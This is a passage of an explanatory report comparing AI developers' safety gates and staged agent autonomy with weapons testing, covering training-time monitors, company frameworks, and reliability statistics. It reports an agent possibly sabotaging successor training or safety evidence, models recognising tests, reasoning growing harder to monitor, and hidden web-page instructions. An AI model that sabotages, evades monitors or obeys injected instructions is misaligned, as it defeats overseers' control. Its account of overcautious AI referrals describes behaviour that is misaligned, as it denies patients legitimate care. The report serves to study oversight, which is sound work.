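The decisions start during training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers now let unfinished models run code and use other software during this practice, so a model can do damage before anyone has decided to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors this stage. Detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. A likely breach of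 a critical security boundary triggers an alert to staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal gate: developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

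Next, the developer decides whether its own staff may use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, engineers confine the model to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. Before and during internal use, they watch the model closely and test its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends).

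Internal use also produces evidence for the later release decision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the account of the model's tests published with it, the company simulated deployment on its staff's traffic to Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misaligned behaviour. Of all these checks, this one most resembles an operational test, because the tasks come from real work. But AI company employees are not typical users, and the developer runs the test itself.

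Before a public release, capability tests measure what a model could do, such as breaking into a computer, and alignment tests measure how it tends to behave. Testers also attack the safeguards, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a web page the agent reads. OpenAI's testing of Astra included alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

A developer can then release the model to a limited group. In 2024, Anthropic set out plans to vet partners who needed looser safeguards on how trustworthy they were and whether their use would be beneficial (Anthropic, 2026). In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in important software.

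OpenAI tried a simpler version of staged release in 2019. It announced the language model GPT-2 in February but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not recall downloaded copies, so between releases it could only watch for misuse and delay the next release.

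After general release, the developer may let the agent do more without asking for approval. The frameworks give much less guidance on this decision than on the earlier ones.

### Anthropic: two thresholds for agents

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds that directly concern agents. Its other thresholds cover help with chemical and biological weapons.

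The first threshold concerns sabotage. A model reaches it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and deceive well enough that it could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic currently thinks this could most easily happen inside an AI company, where an agent might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

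A model reaches the second threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain. Progress has then doubled when a single year brings the gain of two normal years, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. AI could therefore be doing a great deal of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

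The main safeguard for the sabotage threshold is disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' capabilities, behaviour and monitoring. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. For automated research, the company plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, and invest in much stronger security.

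The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

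Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the executives have decided.

Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a release. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated research threshold:

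- Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- All the competitors with such models, or close to having them, have strong safety measures, and Anthropic's do not yet match them.

In other cases, Anthropic can continue if it explains why the benefits justify the risks. It can also choose to stop. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in general release does not by itself prevent staff from using those models.

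### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

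The cybersecurity and self-improvement categories matter most for agents. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would.

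OpenAI treats long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks, as a research topic and has set no threshold for it. An agent that ran an accounts office unattended for a month would therefore trigger extra safeguards under this framework only if it also had one of the three dangerous capabilities.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the 2025 version for covering misalignment during internal deployment, but objected that the framework was a weak commitment because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. By contrast, testers can check a weapon against a number in its specification.

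In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework includes risk tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI still bases decisions about the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework.

### Google DeepMind: an approved safety case

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels as the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The levels most relevant to agents concern cyberattacks, AI research and misalignment. When a model reaches one, the company has to prepare a safety case. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies.

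In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Of the three companies, it therefore has the clearest rule that someone must approve a written argument before staff use a powerful model on a large scale.

An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest changes but called the new governance section thin. It mainly criticised the company for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

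### What the companies changed in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed release of High-capability models with adequate safeguards, and looser requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Mostly looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its current security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
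| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Extended safety case reviews to some internal deployments | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did | Looser |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | Tighter |
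| July 2026 | Anthropic | Required unredacted Risk Reports to go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for its more capable models | Tighter |

Anthropic's February change matters most for the comparison with weapons because it removed a firm consequence for failing a gate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research.

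This is a real problem that no single company can solve. But every developer can make the same argument, and it is most persuasive when competition is fierce, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. When Anthropic gave up the promise, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

OpenAI's April 2025 change was smaller than it first appears. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones. But the older scores measured the risk that remained after safeguards, while the newer levels measure capability before safeguards, so a model could move from medium to High without becoming more dangerous to release. The provision about rivals loosened the policy more.

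The companies have also given themselves more discretion over evidence. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them first. Instead, staff had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. This makes sense if old tests quickly become too easy, but it leaves more to the judgement of people who want to release the model. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its automated research threshold, but admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". In US weapons programmes, by contrast, an official records the criteria for production before companies bid for the development contract.

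### GPT-6 Astra: from a training pause to release

OpenAI applied these rules before it released GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, while the model was still in development, OpenAI decided that it might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was already tightening its controls after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and it then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

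By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many of Astra's workloads. Some Astra training and tests continued under the strictest security controls.

Further tests confirmed the concern. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks from them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to get that rating (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

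The gate led OpenAI to delay work, spend heavily on monitoring and strengthen its safeguards before release. But OpenAI developed many of those safeguards while the model was waiting at the gate, so outsiders had no earlier standard to check them against. The rule about halting development was also hard to apply. In August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra was Critical, and by the time it confirmed this, it had new safeguards ready, so it could follow the rule without ever fully stopping work on the model.

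The system card also reported that Astra's written reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor, which weakened the case for release. OpenAI's monitoring could still work because it examines the model's actions and internal activity too, but the written reasoning had become less useful as evidence just as the model became more dangerous.

In late September, OpenAI withdrew the planned release of GPT-6.1 over security worries, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card on 17 November.

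### Claude Code: fewer requests for approval

Permissions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can widen separately from decisions about the model. Anthropic released the agent as a limited research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. By default, it asked the user before editing a file or running a command that could change something. Users could approve certain commands permanently, accept all edits for a session or, at their own risk, turn the checks off.

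Frequent approval requests can become less useful because people start clicking "yes" without reading them. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox that let the agent work freely within chosen folders and internet addresses. The company reported that this cut requests by 84% in its own use. In March 2026, it added an automatic mode, in which another AI model checks proposed actions and blocks those that look risky.

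Each change let the agent do more between human checks, even when the underlying model stayed the same. Anthropic decided which settings to offer, and customers chose among them. A programmer trying out a game and a bank changing its payment software could choose the same setting, although a mistake at the bank would matter far more. None of the three frameworks requires a new approval for such a change unless it also raises one of the severe risks they cover. OpenAI does test how Astra responds to automated checks, and the system card includes "Respecting Auto-Review" among its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions.

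### The gates side by side

Defence acquisition and AI development differ mainly in who produces the evidence and who decides. An independent agency runs a weapon's operational test, and the buyer decides whether to accept the weapon. AI developers may invite outside testers, but under their own frameworks they choose most of the tests and decide whether to deploy. Governments also have some powers, which vary by country.

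| Gate | Question | Main evidence | Who decides | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | | | | |
| Developmental test | Does the design meet its specification? | Controlled tests by engineers | The milestone decision authority, at Milestone C | Engineers correct the design, or production waits |
| Operational test | Does it work for ordinary users in realistic conditions? | An independent field test and the Director's report | The milestone decision authority, at full-rate production | The official can cancel, order changes or approve it anyway |
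| Legal review | Could forces use it lawfully? | The design, expected use and test data | The state, on its reviewer's advice | The state must restrict its use or not field it |
| **AI agents** | | | | |
| Continued training | Can the company contain the model while training it? | Monitoring and early tests | The developer | Staff pause the run and strengthen controls |
| Internal deployment | Can staff use it safely? | Alignment tests and monitoring | The developer | The model stays in a sandbox or has less access |
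| Limited release | Can chosen users have access? | Checks on the users and early test results | The developer | The developer refuses or withdraws access |
| General release | Are the safeguards adequate for its capabilities? | Capability tests, alignment tests and attacks on the safeguards | The developer's executives | They add safeguards, limit access or delay |
| Wider permissions | Can the agent act without asking? | Experience in use and tests of automated checks | The developer offers settings; the customer chooses | A person keeps approving its actions |

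## How could an agent's autonomy be widened in stages, and how much evidence would each step need?

An organisation could require an agent to complete a set number of tasks without a serious error before letting it act with less approval. The number depends on how rare errors must be. It takes 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of tasks, and almost 30,000 to show that it fails in fewer than 0.01%. Developers' frameworks give little guidance on this step, but weapons production offers a pattern for it. Utah is trying something similar with AI that prescribes medicine.

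### A small first run

Low-rate initial production limits the damage a bad design can do while testers learn how it performs. In the invented drone programme, the Army knew in advance the conditions for starting the small run and for moving to full production. It had built only 100 of its 2,000 drones when the operational test exposed the weak radio, so it could still change the design of the other 1,900.

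A cap on an agent has to apply to its tasks, users, money and permissions, rather than to the number of copies. Capping the number of drones also caps the harm, because each drone flies one mission at a time. But a developer can copy an agent at almost no cost, and a single copy may process thousands of documents overnight.

Going back a stage is easier with software in one respect, since an administrator can withdraw a permission in minutes. But someone must then do the agent's work, and an accounts office that has dismissed its clerks cannot return to manual payments.

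### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah without an office visit. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. It does not treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

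- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

Accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage and a 10% sample each month in the last. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers roughly 500 patients after the first 100, so it would end near the 600th.

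To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to ABC News. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, which gives some side effects time to appear.

The state has also set an operating envelope by contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the service in its proposal and requires all parties to sign any change.

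In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI made by Doctronic has handled prescription renewals since January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason. Doctronic must report each month how often physicians agreed with the AI, and it may renew only medicines on an agreed list.

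### How many clean trials rule out a failure rate

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then completes *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, so such a run is weak evidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1%.

Testers who want confidence *C* that the rate is below *p* need enough trials to make a clean record unlikely for an agent that fails at rate *p*:

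(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials, rounded up:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1% requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up to 299, independent trials with no failures. At the same confidence level, the number of trials for a small failure-rate limit *p* is close to 3 divided by *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

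The 95% means that an agent exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20. It is not the probability that a particular agent is below the limit, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

The table also shows how long a person would need to check the results, at two minutes each, and how many failures to expect if an agent at the limit did a million tasks a day.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time to check them | Failures a day at a million tasks |
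|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours | 100 |

One accounts office might accept a failure rate of 0.01%, which would mean a few wrong payments a year. At the same rate, a developer serving thousands of offices would have 100 failures every day. The right limit therefore depends on how widely people will use the agent, so a rate that was acceptable in a limited release may be too high for general release.

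By the same formula, no errors in 100 Utah cases would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and no errors in 500 would rule out only rates above about 0.6%. These limits are loose for a serious adverse event, so the argument for starting with acne treatments depends more on medical knowledge that they are low-risk. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases could provide stronger statistical evidence than the live stages if the new patients resemble them.

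The 95% agreement target is even less demanding. It allows five disagreements in 100 cases, which would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Physicians can reasonably disagree about acne cream, so a disagreement is not necessarily an error. The state would need to know what the disagreements were about before approving the next stage.

Evidence can also build up slowly. From January to September 2026, Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, according to figures in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). At that pace, reaching 2,995 completed renewals would take almost four years.

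### Strict tests also reject good agents

A test that requires a perfect record will fail many agents that are good enough. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and an agent's true failure rate is a third of that, about 0.033%. Its chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error is 0.99967^2,995, or about 37%, so the office would reject it nearly two-thirds of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, the agent would need a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the limit.

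Testers can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing a few failures. Under each plan in the table, an agent exactly at the 0.1% limit has about a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the better agent passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,995 | 37% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 53% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 86% |

With a longer test, an organisation wrongly rejects fewer good agents but has to do more checking. It may prefer the shorter test if rejection only means another month of supervision, and the longer one if rejection would mean abandoning a useful agent.

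Testers must choose the number of permitted failures before they start. An office that restarts the test after every failure will eventually get a clean run by luck. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts.

### When trials resemble one another

The formula assumes that each task is an independent sample of the work the agent will later do, which is often untrue in real tests. An agent that reads one supplier's invoice correctly will probably do the same with the next 29 in that layout, so those 30 invoices provide less information than 30 from different suppliers.

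Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of similar tasks in each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a test uses 3,000 invoices from 100 suppliers, with 30 from each, and the correlation is 0.5. The test then provides about as much evidence as 3,000 / 15.5, or about 190, independent trials. A test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%, although the office thought it had ruled out rates above 0.1%.

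Language models show this kind of grouping. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) analysed 50 answers from a small model, Qwen3-8B, to each question in six benchmarks. On every benchmark, the mix of right, wrong and invalid answers was more similar between two batches for the same question than between batches for different questions. Evaluators therefore learn little about other questions by repeating one.

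Trying each task only once can also mislead testers, because it doesn't show how consistently the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent reads 97 of 100 invoices correctly on the first try, but only 85 correctly on all five tries. It misread the other 12 at least once after getting them right the first time.

An office should therefore test its agent on many different invoices and run some of them several times, with small changes in layout or wording. It should also record other measures besides average accuracy. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, reports the share of cases that a system gets right on every attempt. It separately reports how often all attempts reach the same verdict, because a system can be consistently wrong.

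Failures can also come in clusters after release, because many customers use copies of the same agent. An average of 100 failures a day over a year might mean no failures on most days and 36,500 on the day a popular accounting program changes its invoice layout.

### Removing the human reviewer

Evidence gathered while a person checks an agent's work reflects the performance of both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of payments and a clerk catches 95% of those errors. After review, only one payment in 2,000 contains a serious error. If the office takes that record as proof that the agent is reliable and removes the clerk, the rate will rise to one in 100.

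The office should therefore count errors in what the agent proposed, before any correction. A lack of harm is much weaker evidence. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reported no safety incidents in the Doctronic pilot, but physicians were still overseeing all of the AI's decisions.

Counting proposals works only if the reviewer notices the errors. If a clerk catches half of them, a clean record that seems to show a failure rate below 0.1% supports a limit of only 0.2%. Clerks who see the agent's answer first may accept it too readily, so in the early stages they can prepare their own answers before looking. Later, the office can plant errors to see how many they catch. If a clerk catches 59 out of 59 planted errors, the zero-failure formula gives a catch rate above 95%, with 95% confidence.

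Doctronic's results have some of these weaknesses. In the first five months, its physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's proposed renewals, or 97% after counting a second physician's opinion, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask an important question. The state has started an independent review.

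The reviewer also handles cases that the agent does not decide. Doctronic's AI referred 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. The company can adjust the system to approve more of these requests. That may help patients, but the 91% agreement rate would not cover the newly approved cases, because it comes from requests the AI already considered suitable for renewal. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool faced at first.

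### Four stages for an office agent

The accounts office from the earlier example could widen its agent's permissions in four stages. Suppose the office pays 600 invoices a week and defines a serious error as a payment to the wrong account or for the wrong amount, even if it is corrected before the money is sent. The limits below are illustrative, and a real office would set them according to how much it could afford to lose.

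| Stage | Permissions | Evidence needed to move up | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Read invoices and supplier records; no access to the bank | 299 invoices without a serious error, compared with payments the clerk worked out separately | The clerk stops using the suggestions |
| Act with approval | Enter payments, but not send them | 2,995 payments without a serious error before correction; the clerk catches all 59 planted errors | After a serious error, the agent goes back to suggesting |
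| Act with later review | Send up to $1,000 to known suppliers and $50,000 a day in total; the bank holds each payment for a day | 29,956 payments without a serious error, all checked by the clerk | The clerk cancels held payments, and approval in advance resumes |
| Act alone | Same limits, but no delay at the bank | Continuing checks of a random 10% of payments | After a serious error, the delay and full review resume |

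At every stage, a person has to approve any new supplier or change of bank account. These cases are uncommon, so the test might include few of them, but a mistake or fraud could be expensive.

The one-day delay makes later review more useful because the clerk can catch a wrong payment before the money has gone. An agent that sends emails or deletes files would need a similar delay or a backup. If nobody can reverse an action, the office has good reason to keep requiring approval in advance.

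At 600 invoices a week, the first stage takes about half a week, the second five weeks and the third 50 weeks. The developer would probably replace the underlying model during that time, which might restart the count. At two minutes an invoice, full review also takes a clerk 20 hours a week, while a 10% sample takes only two, so managers will be tempted to move to the next stage early.

A lower spending limit can partly replace evidence. The office makes about 31,000 payments a year. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would expect about 31 wrong payments and, with a limit of $1,000 on each, would lose at most about $31,000. A longer test showing that the rate was below 0.01% would cut that possible loss to about $3,100. Lowering the limit to $100 after the shorter test would have the same effect, but a person would then have to approve every invoice above $100.

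A developer could collect the evidence faster by pooling results from many offices. At a million tasks a day, its customers would generate 29,956 trials in about 43 minutes, though someone would still have to check the results. The pooled rate could also hide poor results at an office whose suppliers use unusual invoices, so each customer would need some local tests.

Sampling in the last stage may be slow to detect a decline in the agent's reliability. If the failure rate rose to 1%, a clerk checking 60 payments a week would have about a 45% chance of seeing an error in the first week. If it rose to 0.1%, the first error would take an average of about 17 weeks to appear in the sample, and the agent would have made about ten errors by then. Complaints from suppliers might reveal the problem sooner, so the office should count them, as well as errors in the sample, as grounds for rollback.

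### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures, such as deleting a company's financial records, would be so damaging that even a rate of 0.01% is far too high. If a developer's agents did a million tasks a day and the developer would accept one such failure a year, the limit would be one in 365 million tasks. Showing that the agents met it would take about 1.1 billion trials without such a failure, or three years of full operation, so most of the evidence would arrive after the developer had decided whether to widen the agents' autonomy.

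Software engineers have faced this problem before. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish the failure rates expected of critical aircraft systems. A common target was one failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate that rate by the zero-failure formula, a single computer would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing.

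Butler and Finelli also rejected running several versions of a program side by side as a solution, because nobody could show at such low rates that the versions failed independently. The same objection applies when one AI model checks another's actions. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of tasks and the checker independently misses 1% of those mistakes, a dangerous mistake gets through in only one task in 10,000. But if both models learned from similar data, they may misunderstand the same situations, and the true rate could be much higher.

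Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that testers who start with almost no knowledge of a system, and then see it run for a period without failure, should give it only about an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. For separate tasks, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of completing *m* more tasks without failure after *n* such tasks is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). Under that assumption, an agent that has completed 3,000 tasks without failure has about a 50% chance of completing another 3,000 without failure, a 9% chance of completing another 30,000, and a 0.3% chance of completing another million. A developer that moves straight from a few thousand supervised tasks to general release should therefore expect new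 failures.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock called for other ways to demonstrate safety and for rules that could adapt as evidence accumulated.

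For the rarest failures, an office has to rely more on restricting the agent than on measuring it. If the bank itself enforces the $50,000 daily limit, the office does not need to estimate how often the agent would try to empty the account, but it does need to test the limit and make sure the agent cannot change it. Blocked payments are also worth investigating, because these near misses are likely to be more common than disasters and can reveal a fault before it causes a large loss.

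## Can an agent without a fixed mission be tested for operational use?

Testers can find out whether an agent is ready for a stated use, such as paying the invoices of one accounts office, but not whether it is ready for everything its customers might ask of it. An operational test samples the work a system will do in service, and nobody yet knows what that work will be when a developer releases a general-purpose agent.

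### The missing mission

The Army's test agency knew the mission, the users and the threat before it planned the invented drone's operational test. The Army could therefore treat the drone's 52% success rate as an estimate of performance in the war it was preparing for.

The developer of a general-purpose agent knows much less. Customers choose the tasks after release, and they differ in how clearly they give instructions and how well they spot mistakes. The threat also depends on where customers deploy the agent. An agent that reads only a company's own files will rarely encounter malicious instructions, but one that answers emails from strangers may do so every day.

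Without a known mix of tasks, a pass rate has no clear meaning, because it is a weighted average:

overall failure rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Each *w* is the share of the agent's work made up of one kind of task, and each *p* is the agent's failure rate on that kind of task. Testers can measure failure rates for the kinds of task they think of, but customers determine the shares.

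Suppose a developer tests an agent on 1,000 tasks, and a law office and a software company then each give it 1,000 tasks of their own.

| Kind of task | Failure rate | Developer's test | Law office | Software company |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summarising documents | 1% | 400 | 800 | 100 |
| Updating spreadsheets | 4% | 400 | 150 | 200 |
| Changing software | 20% | 200 | 50 | 700 |
| **Total failures** | | **60 (6%)** | **24 (2.4%)** | **149 (14.9%)** |

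The developer could truthfully advertise a failure rate of 6%. That is about two and a half times the rate at the law office and about two-fifths of the rate at the software company, although both use the same agent.

If the developer publishes the failure rate for each kind of task, customers who know their own mix of tasks can work out a better estimate. But a customer's spreadsheets may be messier than the developer's, and there is no failure rate for kinds of task that nobody tested. Failures also differ in severity. A poor summary may waste an hour, while a faulty change to payment software could affect thousands of people.

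### How uneven are agents?

The mix of tasks matters because agents fail more often at some tasks than at others. Using OpenAI's records of its own research work, *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

Success varied even more with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A manager who knew only the 46% figure might spend too much time checking the monitoring and too little checking the code.

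These figures have an advantage over most benchmarks because the tasks came from people who needed the work done. However, OpenAI's researchers probably understand agents better than most customers do, and they choose what to delegate. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March, and OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned since then. Such a change can raise the success rate even if the agents don't improve. If agents did only monitoring and model-serving code, for example, raising monitoring from a tenth to nine-tenths of the tasks would lift the overall success rate from about 30% to about 74%.

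METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, summarises a model's performance as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

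Models did worse when the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean an agent can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

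The horizons are uncertain. For the task suite it introduced in January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis.

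The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

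Benchmarks may also overstate how well agents do everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculated that time horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long on benchmarks as in OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam had to convert scores from a different index into time horizons, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But Newsroom America reported that OpenAI had also found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

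Part of this gap may come from instructions too vague for anyone to follow. A benchmark designer would reasonably remove such tasks, but an operational tester should keep them because typical users give vague instructions.

### Testing one agent does not test a team
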